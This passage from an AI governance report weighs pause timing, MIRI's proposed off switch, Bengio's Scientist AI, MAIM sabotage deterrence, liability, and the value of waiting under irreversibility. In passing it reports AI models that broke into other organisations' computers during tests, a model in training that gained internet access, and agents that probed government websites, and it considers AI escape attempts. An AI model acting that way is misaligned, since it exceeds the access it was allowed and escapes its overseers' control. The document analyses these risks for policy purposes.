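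In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly now and pausing late, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once a company has a system with human-level general intelligence, researchers can study that system instead of guessing what it will be like. He expects this research to progress rapidly for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore comes just before deployment and lasts from a few months to a few years.

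He also thinks long delays have a cost that their supporters overlook. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligent system might cure. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because their risk of dying each year would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Then immediate deployment raises life expectancy if

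(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the promised medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best time to deploy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of deploying today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the best time is now. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50%.

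| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait makes the most sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting improves safety little while people continue to die, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

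Many people would find the last column shocking. At a 20% yearly reduction, accepting a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is optimal in the model. This follows from counting only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction if future generations count. In the preface to a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a forum, he says he had planned to analyse the question from that perspective too, but set that analysis aside. He does not claim that his models alone justify any policy.

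Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at deployment, so the main harm from keeping a finished system in the laboratory for a year is the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime. Gan includes the danger of operating the system during the wait. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which is evidence against treating the laboratory as safe. A late pause is much more attractive if companies can isolate the system they are studying.

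The best time to deploy may depend on test results rather than being a fixed date. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to deploy soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He points out that such tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused in 2026, but for weeks rather than months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the details of its August pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives the details of Anthropic's pause. The length of OpenAI's September pause comes from the IT之家 report.

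| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came before it | The break-in at Hugging Face | Misconfigured tests in which its models breached three organisations | A model in training gained internet access |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release; separately, its largest planned training run | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models |
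| How long | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Several weeks for the training environments | 11 days |

The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to the model that gained internet access. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

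The companies made these pauses to fix particular faults, and could restart once they had fixed them. Such pauses leave the wider problem of controlling more capable models largely unchanged. Even if OpenAI had moved all its computing power to safety research for 11 days, and that research had been as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, it would have removed only about 8% of the later danger.

They were also too short to show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Yet it paused some of its work a few months later without any such promise. A company's willingness to stop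 for a few weeks to fix an embarrassing fault is weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. As Gan summarises it, he argued that slower capability gains could add a year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because it could not achieve the other two alone.

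OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory or company, should decide the pace of AI. This would solve the problem of a company losing its lead by pausing alone. The argument could also give a company a reason to keep going until a government acts.

### Rivals, and what brings a pause to an end

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ in who could end them.

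| Who pauses | What ends the pause | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, using up its lead | A competitor catches up | It may be too short, because leads are a few months at most |
| One government | The government lifts it | Work may move abroad, or into the armed forces if they are exempt |
| Many governments, by agreement | They agree to lift it, or the agreement collapses | Countries may cheat, or the ban may become permanent |

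He finds the company's pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But it ends when a rival catches up, whether or not the system is safe by then. The same is true of a national pause if the government intends to speed up again as soon as its lead is in danger.

The AI Futures Project accepts this limit and still thinks a year of American restraint would be valuable. China might also slow down, since it has its own reasons to fear dangerous AI. Racing may not preserve the American lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. A company that slowed its research while rapidly improving its security could end up with a larger lead in the systems that matter most.

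This argument is strongest while security is poor but improving. It would be much weaker against a rival making progress independently. The estimate of a year rests on a judgment about how much of China's progress depends on American work. Gan treats the year as fixed and does not model how the rival might respond.

If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with regulations that add paperwork without reducing danger. The AI Futures Project hopes instead that a moderate early slowdown would set a precedent and teach officials how to run a stricter one. Its members disagree about whether aggressive slowing should begin today, but agree that it should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect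 between 2027 and 2030.

### Building an off switch before anyone needs it

A year's delay may be far too short. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that making superintelligent AI safe could take decades of research. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks building such systems soon would probably cause human extinction. They want governments to prepare for a worldwide halt by setting up an "off switch", which is everything governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. The halt itself would be the decision to use it.

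The off switch would have to include:

- ways to find and monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and to check that nobody is using them for forbidden work
- legal powers, and a clear chain of command for stopping training or shutting down models in use
- international agreements on what is forbidden and what happens to a country that breaks the rules
- security for model weights and for research methods that would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips
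- emergency plans for an AI system that has escaped its developers' control

A mechanism for halting AI activity could have several settings, so governments could stop one type of activity or impose a short pause without halting everything. It would also need safeguards against misuse, because an official could use it to seize power, or an AI system could use it to shut down its competitors.

MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal (2026) says building all this could take years. Governments would therefore have to start long before they needed it. The chance to build it may also disappear. Only a few companies can make the necessary chips at present, so governments could control production, but this would be much harder if it spread to more companies and countries.

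A "warning shot" could trigger the halt, such as an AI system that tries to escape and gain power but fails. Barnett and Scher describe three stages:

1. Governments deal with the immediate danger, for example by shutting down the escaped system.
2. They impose a pause of months or years. The United States might begin alone if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate with other countries.
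3. They replace the pause with a moratorium lasting years or decades.

Governments could act before any accident. They have good reason to because, as MIRI argues, nobody can count on a survivable accident to serve as a warning. But politicians would then have to stop a profitable technology based only on arguments and test results, and a false alarm would be expensive.

The halt would end when researchers had justified confidence that progress could resume without a risk of catastrophe, which is a much vaguer condition than repairing a faulty test environment. Someone would have to decide how much confidence is enough, and they might always find a reason to wait another year. Bostrom suggests this could happen even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. If the decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, each new group has a personal interest in waiting a few more decades. A review date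 and a published list of tests would make the decision harder to avoid, but only if people could agree on what the tests should show.

A permanent halt would lose the benefits that Bostrom hopes for. MIRI replies that many kinds of AI could remain legal, including specialised systems for medical research, so patients would still get some of the benefits. Narrow systems would probably produce fewer cures than a safe superintelligence, but they might still save many of the people whose deaths Bostrom attributes to delay.

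The monitoring could also continue after it is no longer needed. Barnett and Scher rate their plan as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a harmful political order. They argue that a treaty with the same obligations for everyone is safer than letting one country enforce a halt on the rest. Bostrom worries that any enforcement system strict enough to work could push the world toward totalitarianism.

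Governments could start building the off switch without agreeing about the risk of extinction, because they could use the same controls against terrorists. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their existing AI dialogue to prepare ways to check each other's compliance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want democratic governments to build up their ability to regulate AI while avoiding overregulation in the short term. They think governments can do this without meaningfully slowing innovation. MIRI expects that governments will need this ability to stop AI development, whereas Winter and Bullock want it in case regulation proves necessary.

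### The jump when a pause ends

If chip production continues during a pause, companies will have far more computing power when it ends. If their computing power doubles every six months, they would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause. They could then make in weeks advances that would once have taken many months. People who study AI call this unused capacity an overhang.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months if the company then develops as fast as it can. This early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Waiting with a weak model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but spending less time with the dangerous models that come later removes 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead, because the model in use during the wait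 is already too dangerous.

This result assumes that step hazard is the same however fast a company advances, which is doubtful for a very sudden jump. Developers would have less time to test each model before training the next, and hospitals and power companies less time to prepare for what it could do. They would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. The AI Futures Project thinks this danger is greater with an international agreement than with a national pause, because an agreement could leave much more computing power unused and might collapse suddenly.

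Learn-then-replay avoids the jump by holding the company to its original pace after the pause, even though it could go faster. A government can require this of its own companies as long as it can enforce the rule. If a treaty collapsed because its members no longer trusted one another, no one could make them restart slowly.

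## Altering the risk by changing what is built, in what order and by whom

A government that cannot stop AI development may still be able to influence what kind of AI people build, what they build first, and who builds it. Such measures often reduce one danger by accepting another, much as solar geoengineering would cool the planet but create new risks.

### Building a system without goals

Leading companies are building agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but would have no goals and very few ways to act, because it would only estimate probabilities.

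One part of the system, the world model, would generate theories that might explain the data. The other part would use these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would treat a human statement as evidence that somebody said it, not as a fact. If thousands of people wrote online that a drug was safe, the system would have to account for why they wrote it, including the possibility that they were selling the drug. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, and may learn to imitate the sellers' aims along with their style.

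The safety argument depends on consequence invariance. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that this means training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers. The paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio created to develop the idea. For example, a system's forecast of a bank run could come true because customers read it and rushed to withdraw their money. If its trainers rewarded it for being right, it could learn to make forecasts that cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues would also ask it to predict what would happen in a world where its forecast had no effect.

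*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) writes the condition for a predictor Q as

Q = σQ for every σ

where each σ shuffles the consequences of predictions and leaves everything else the same. LawZero claims that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training encourages that.

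Consequence invariance does not guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that gives the same answer to every question also satisfies it. The argument also assumes that training has no other tendency to select dangerous predictors, which consequence invariance makes plausible but does not prove. If a company kept whichever version its customers liked best, the consequences of the answers would still influence the system.

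A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and a group of agents takes 1,000 actions a day. If every action came close to the limit, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%.

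Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Developers would therefore need a new guardrail before deploying each more capable agent. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to turn an existing model into a guardrail. They are also working on a Scientist AI trained from scratch, which still has a long way to go. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing its core components at scale.

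Anyone with full access to a Scientist AI could turn it back into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the action, reporting the result and asking again. Being easy to reverse is usually an advantage in a safety measure, but here it is a weakness because a thief or a reckless competitor could reverse it too. People could also still misuse the system. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories still favour agents because of the prospect of quick profits. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Bengio, despite proposing this design, wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

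### Building the defence before the threat

Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn this into a principle for research funding and regulation. Governments would delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it:

- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous
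- defensive technologies, which protect people from it
- substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk

Low-emission energy is their main example of a substitute. A Scientist AI would substitute for an agent if scientists could use it for the same research.

For a defensive technology, what matters is the gap between two dates:

period of exposure = date the defence is ready − date the threat arrives

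Suppose that AI systems will be able to help terrorists design a new virus from month 18, but that most public buildings will not have equipment to remove viruses from the air until month 30. People would be exposed for 12 months. A pause that delayed both technologies by a year would leave this gap unchanged. If the government paid to have the equipment installed by month 24, and AI companies withheld the capability until then, there would be no gap. Either step alone would still leave people exposed for six months.

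Someone has to foresee the threat early enough to develop a defence, and be able to influence when the threat, the defence or both arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that such foresight and influence are sometimes possible. In the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), they add that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is plausible for a recurring danger such as fraud, because a late defence still protects later victims, but it would not help with a catastrophe that kills everyone the first time.

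Delay is the harder part of the plan. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post, quotes the researchers' warning that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the work. If only AI is delayed, another dangerous technology might arrive first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that delay is no longer worthwhile once another year of safety research would remove less existential risk than other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would add by possibly arriving that year. If research removed 0.5 percentage points of risk in the first year and that amount halved each year, while other technologies added 0.1 points a year, the delay should last three years.

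Governments can stop funding a defence or lift a delay, but nobody can make published research secret again. Speeding up work on some defences, such as programs that find flaws in software, can also help attackers, who can use the same tools.

### One developer or many

Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, which are more dangerous. A single project could work more slowly and carefully, but whoever controlled it might gain power that nobody could take away.

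One option is a national "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission has suggested. Another is an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that satellites could easily spot a national project and that China would not wait for it to succeed. It also rejects leaving AI development and publication unrestricted, because terrorists could then use the most capable systems.

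A national project ends competition at home but may intensify it abroad, depending partly on the relationship between the countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a game-theory model of such a rivalry. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, another game-theory paper, "The Manhattan Trap", concludes that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

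The trade-off can be written as

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − c)

where n is the number of developers, a the chance that each causes a catastrophic accident, and c the chance that somebody uses AI to gain permanent, unaccountable power. The values below are invented.

| Arrangement | Accident risk per developer | Risk of permanent power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five competing developers | 3% | 2% | 16% |
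| One project with good checks on its leaders | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| One project with poor checks on its leaders | 2% | 20% | 22% |

With these accident risks, a single project is safer only if the chance that its leaders seize permanent power is below about 14%. The formula also assumes that the five developers' accidents are independent. If they used the same methods and would all fail together, their total risk would be only 5%, and both single projects would be worse.

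A government that wants a single project has to create it before many companies can build similar systems. It could later share the project's results with other developers, but the people in charge would have a strong motive to refuse. Moving from many developers to a single project is harder still, because no government can take back knowledge that has already spread around the world.

### Deterrence by sabotage

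*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that no country be allowed to win the AI race. States would sabotage any rival AI project that they believed might dominate or destroy them and, knowing this, neither side would try to win. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions, shown here with a rough judgment of whether the attacker could reverse each one.

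| Action | Example | Could the attacker take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | There is little damage to undo |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model during training | Mostly, because developers can restart from a saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling | Mostly, after repairs |
| Physical strike | Firing missiles at a data centre | No; people can rebuild it, but not undo deaths or a war |
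| Broader hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | No |

Putting data centres underground would offer little protection from rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. The strategy is intended to produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while states develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

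The critics doubt that sabotage is a strong enough threat. A government that weighs only the expected gains and losses would give up its project if

(1 − s) × G < K + P

where s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the value of winning, K the money saved by giving up now, and P any further punishment. If winning is worth $10 trillion and giving up saves $100 billion, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time. A punishment worth $2 trillion would lower this to 79%.

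In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them. The actions that are easiest to reverse are therefore the least frightening, and a state wanting a credible threat would have to move toward missiles or attacks on other targets. He accepts that cautious leaders might give up at a lower chance of failure than the formula suggests.

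Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would be useful even if the rival continued, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence, but of a weaker claim than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which said states must assume that rivals will disable their projects before completion.

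The two sides also disagree about when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no time to respond, and that companies could approach it so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that governments would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague threat can still deter. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which spies can monitor more easily. That would make deterrence more practical but would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

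Sabotage may also become impossible. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough to let rival governments observe and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as security improves, physical attack may be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the risk of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever policy states adopt. If governments would attack each other's data centres anyway, an agreed escalation ladder and regular talks could prevent misunderstandings. But Abecassis asks why states are not already sabotaging AI progress. If they would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, teaching them to regard AI development as an act of war could cause the conflict MAIM is supposed to manage.

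Two proposals from RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, so that countries have less to gain from attacking one another. Building resilience takes longer than announcing a missile threat, but a government can abandon the effort without starting a war.

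### Liability and insurance

Liability and insurance change who bears a loss. If a court orders an AI company to compensate its victims, the company or its insurer pays for harm the victims would otherwise have borne. The payment doesn't reduce the original damage, but it can help victims recover, which contributes to adjustment. The prospect of paying can also make a company more careful, which contributes to prevention.

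*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be solely liable for a catastrophic accident, up to a limit, even if nobody proved negligence, and would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter regulation, but does not consider this a substitute for regulation.

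The main problem with liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is only $0.5 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could cover all or most of a $20 billion loss. Adding that much insurance to the company's own assets would raise the expected payment to $0.7 billion, still only 7% of the expected harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also includes a limit on the largest possible loss among its criteria for insurability, and some AI catastrophes have no such limit.

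One solution is to punish smaller accidents that indicate a larger danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts do this through punitive damages. If the company above had a 50% chance of causing such an accident, damages of $20 billion would make its expected payment equal to society's expected loss. But these accidents may be hard to identify, and a catastrophe may come without one. The paper instead proposes that the government insure the largest risks, charge companies according to how dangerous they are, and spend the money on safety research.

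A legislature can repeal these rules, but it has to pass them before companies make the decisions it wants to influence. Poorly priced insurance could also make companies more reckless, since somebody else would pay for their mistakes. After extinction, there would be no victims to compensate and no court to order compensation. The same paper notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. A fee that companies pay in advance can still reduce the risk of such a catastrophe, but only by changing what they do before it happens.

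### Whether altering is a separate kind of response

The best argument against making "altering" a separate class is that the other three seem to cover everything these measures do. A Scientist AI prevents some losses of control. Differential technology development delays a threat and speeds up adjustment to it. MAIM is an attempt to delay by force, and liability pays for prevention and recovery. All of them have side effects, but so does a pause, and side effects can be described without a fourth class. Once someone has estimated how a measure changes the likelihood, size and date of every possible harm, calling it "altering" adds no information.

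The best argument for a separate class is that a measure can change which catastrophe is likely without changing the total risk. Suppose a government replaces the five competing developers with one project, whose leaders might seize permanent power. The risk of an accident falls from 14% to 2%, the risk of someone seizing permanent power rises from 2% to 14%, and the total stays at 16%. The measure would count as prevention only if we ignored the risk of a seizure of power, and it doesn't make a catastrophe less severe or delay it. Yet many people would care deeply about the change, and they would disagree about whether it was an improvement.

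The second argument is stronger, but it does not justify putting all five measures in a separate class. Differential technology development mostly combines delaying and adjusting, except when it replaces one technology with another. MAIM is a delay that also exchanges some AI risk for a risk of war. Liability and concentrating development are the clearest cases of altering the risk. Liability can move a loss from one person to another without changing its size. A Scientist AI prevents failures if a company uses it to check agents that it would have built anyway, but it alters the risk if the company sells it instead of agents, in which case the people to worry about are the customers.

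## How irreversibility changes the value of acting now

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and a government that merges its country's AI developers into one project may be unable to split them up again. Either might do better to wait, even if acting now looks worthwhile on average. Waiting has value when people will know more later and can still act on what they learn.

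### What waiting to learn is worth

Economists first worked out how irreversibility changes the value of acting now for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper published the same year, pointed out that when a choice is uncertain and irreversible, ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of being able to decide later with more information. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. If the officials preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but if they allow logging now, they can't reverse it after learning how much people valued the forest.

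A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can reason in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the release is worth 10 if the model is safe and −20 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 30%. The developer can publish now or wait a year, by which time it will know whether the model is harmful. Waiting costs a fifth of the benefit. (That fifth has to cover everything lost by waiting, including any harm that existing systems do in the meantime.)

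publish now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

wait and learn: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6

wait without learning: 0

The last figure is 0 because a developer that had learned nothing would expect to lose 0.4 by publishing a year late (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20), so it would never publish.

The quasi-option value is what the learning adds:

quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting without learning

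Here it is 5.6 − 0 = 5.6. It can never be negative, because a developer that can choose separately for a safe model and a harmful one does at least as well on average as one that must make the same choice for both. A developer that compared publishing now with never publishing, without considering waiting, would see a gain of 1 and publish, although waiting would bring 5.6.

With these numbers, waiting would be worthwhile even if it reduced the benefit by 85%, but it has to produce some information. If tests caught only half of all harmful models and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 2.6. If they caught fewer than about 23%, the developer should publish now. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay can also make sense when the action itself may become more beneficial later, for instance because defenders have had time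 to repair their software.

Some flaws also appear only when many people use a model, so a developer that keeps the model in a laboratory will not find them. Offering it first as a monitored online service may be better than either choice in the example, because the developer can learn from real use and still withdraw the model.

### The price of keeping a choice open

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. Pindyck had already observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investments are hard to undo but easy to postpone. A company that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the company's option, so the option's value is part of the factory's cost, even though the company doesn't pay it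 in cash.

Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of the right to postpone a decision by comparing it with having to act now or never. In the example, a developer who must decide now would publish and get 1. Being able to postpone raises this to 5.6, so the right is worth 4.6, and the developer should give up at most that much to keep it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that Dixit and Pindyck's measure is equivalent to the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that later work found a difference. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from being able to wait. The difference matters most when a mistake can be reversed with little loss. Suppose the developer could reverse a harmful release, reducing the total loss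 from 20 to 3.

| | Harmful release costs 20 | Harmful release costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 | 6.1 |
| Wait and learn | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 4.7 |
| Quasi-option value | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's measure | 4.6 | 0 |
| Best choice | Wait | Publish now |

In the second column, learning would still be worth 0.9 to a developer that waited, but waiting would be a mistake, so a positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify delay. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the gain over never acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. Here the gain is 6.1, which exceeds the sum of the two values, 0.9 + 4.7 = 5.6.

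### How irreversible is irreversible?

Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. For practical purposes, he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and asks how much it would cost to restore what was lost. People can replant a forest, but sometimes only at a prohibitive cost.

The example shows how far along the continuum a developer has to be before it should wait. Publishing now is better if a harmful release costs less than about 4.7 in total, and that total depends on time, cost and completeness:

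- **Time.** If a harmful release does 1 unit of damage a month until someone stops it, they have to stop it within about four and a half months.
- **Completeness.** If someone can act at once but undo only part of a loss of 20, they have to undo at least 77% of it.
- **Cost.** Whatever the developer spends on reversing the release counts towards the 4.7, so an expensive recall leaves less room for delay or lasting damage.

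The forum post adds that harm can fade over time. For example, a published model that finds software flaws will become less dangerous as programmers fix those flaws. A model that helps people make a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer, so the consequences of publishing a model can vary widely even though the act is always irreversible.

### Precaution about harm that nobody can undo

International agreements often treat irreversible harm as a special case. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Sunstein calls the general idea the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Its supporters prefer acting now and learning later to waiting for more information.

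The reasoning is the same as for the developer, who keeps the choice open by waiting. When a danger is already growing, keeping the choice open may require action. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who described modest early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option to stop or slow global warming more cheaply later. Similarly, a government that starts monitoring AI chips now is paying for the ability to halt dangerous work later, whether or not it ever does.

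Permanence alone does not justify much precaution. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for a special precautionary principle. On one reading, irreversibility only makes a serious harm more serious, so a precautionary principle for irreversible harm becomes part of a broader principle about catastrophic or significant harm. On the economic reading, irreversibility adds a separate reason for precaution, because people lose the chance to act on what they learn later. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case on both readings.

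Sunstein also describes a different, ethical concern. People who mourn an extinct species usually mourn the loss of something unique, which they never valued in the way they value money. A permanent loss of human control over the future might be similar. If so, −20 describes it poorly, although anyone who has to choose still needs some way to compare it with what they would give up to avoid it.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

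Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policy costs may be impossible to recover, as with money spent on specialised equipment such as fishing boats. A company that builds a secure data centre to comply with a rule cannot get all its money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. Sunstein adds that a precaution can create another irreversible risk, as when a country replaces fossil fuels with nuclear power. He quotes Fisher, who wrote in a later paper on climate policy that it is unclear in the abstract whether governments should invest less while they wait for information or invest sooner in case the damage proves catastrophic.

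In the example, waiting is valuable partly because the developer can still publish a model that proves safe. Suppose instead that a government forbids the release for a year while it investigates, and that it might never lift the ban, even from a safe model. If z is the chance of this, waiting is worth

5.6 × (1 − z)

and the government should forbid the release only if this is more than the value of allowing it now.

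| Loss from a harmful release | Value of allowing it now | Waiting is better if z is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 6.1 | Waiting is never better |

A government should accept even a high risk of overregulating when the potential harm is large and permanent. But if the harm is moderate, a small chance that a ban becomes permanent is enough reason not to impose it. A restriction meant to be temporary can therefore still do harm, even though a legislature could repeal it.

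Delay can also cause losses that ending the delay could not reverse. People could die whom Bostrom hopes superintelligence would save, a company could lose its lead over its rivals, or countries could miss the chance to agree on controlling chip production while few of them can make advanced chips.

Sunstein concludes that whether to act now or wait depends on how likely and how large the losses from each choice are. For climate change, he thinks the irreversible damage justifies irreversible spending on cutting emissions. AI policymakers need to make the same comparison separately for each measure, because stopping one release for a few months puts much less at risk than banning a whole line of research worldwide.

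### When the prospect of learning justifies less caution

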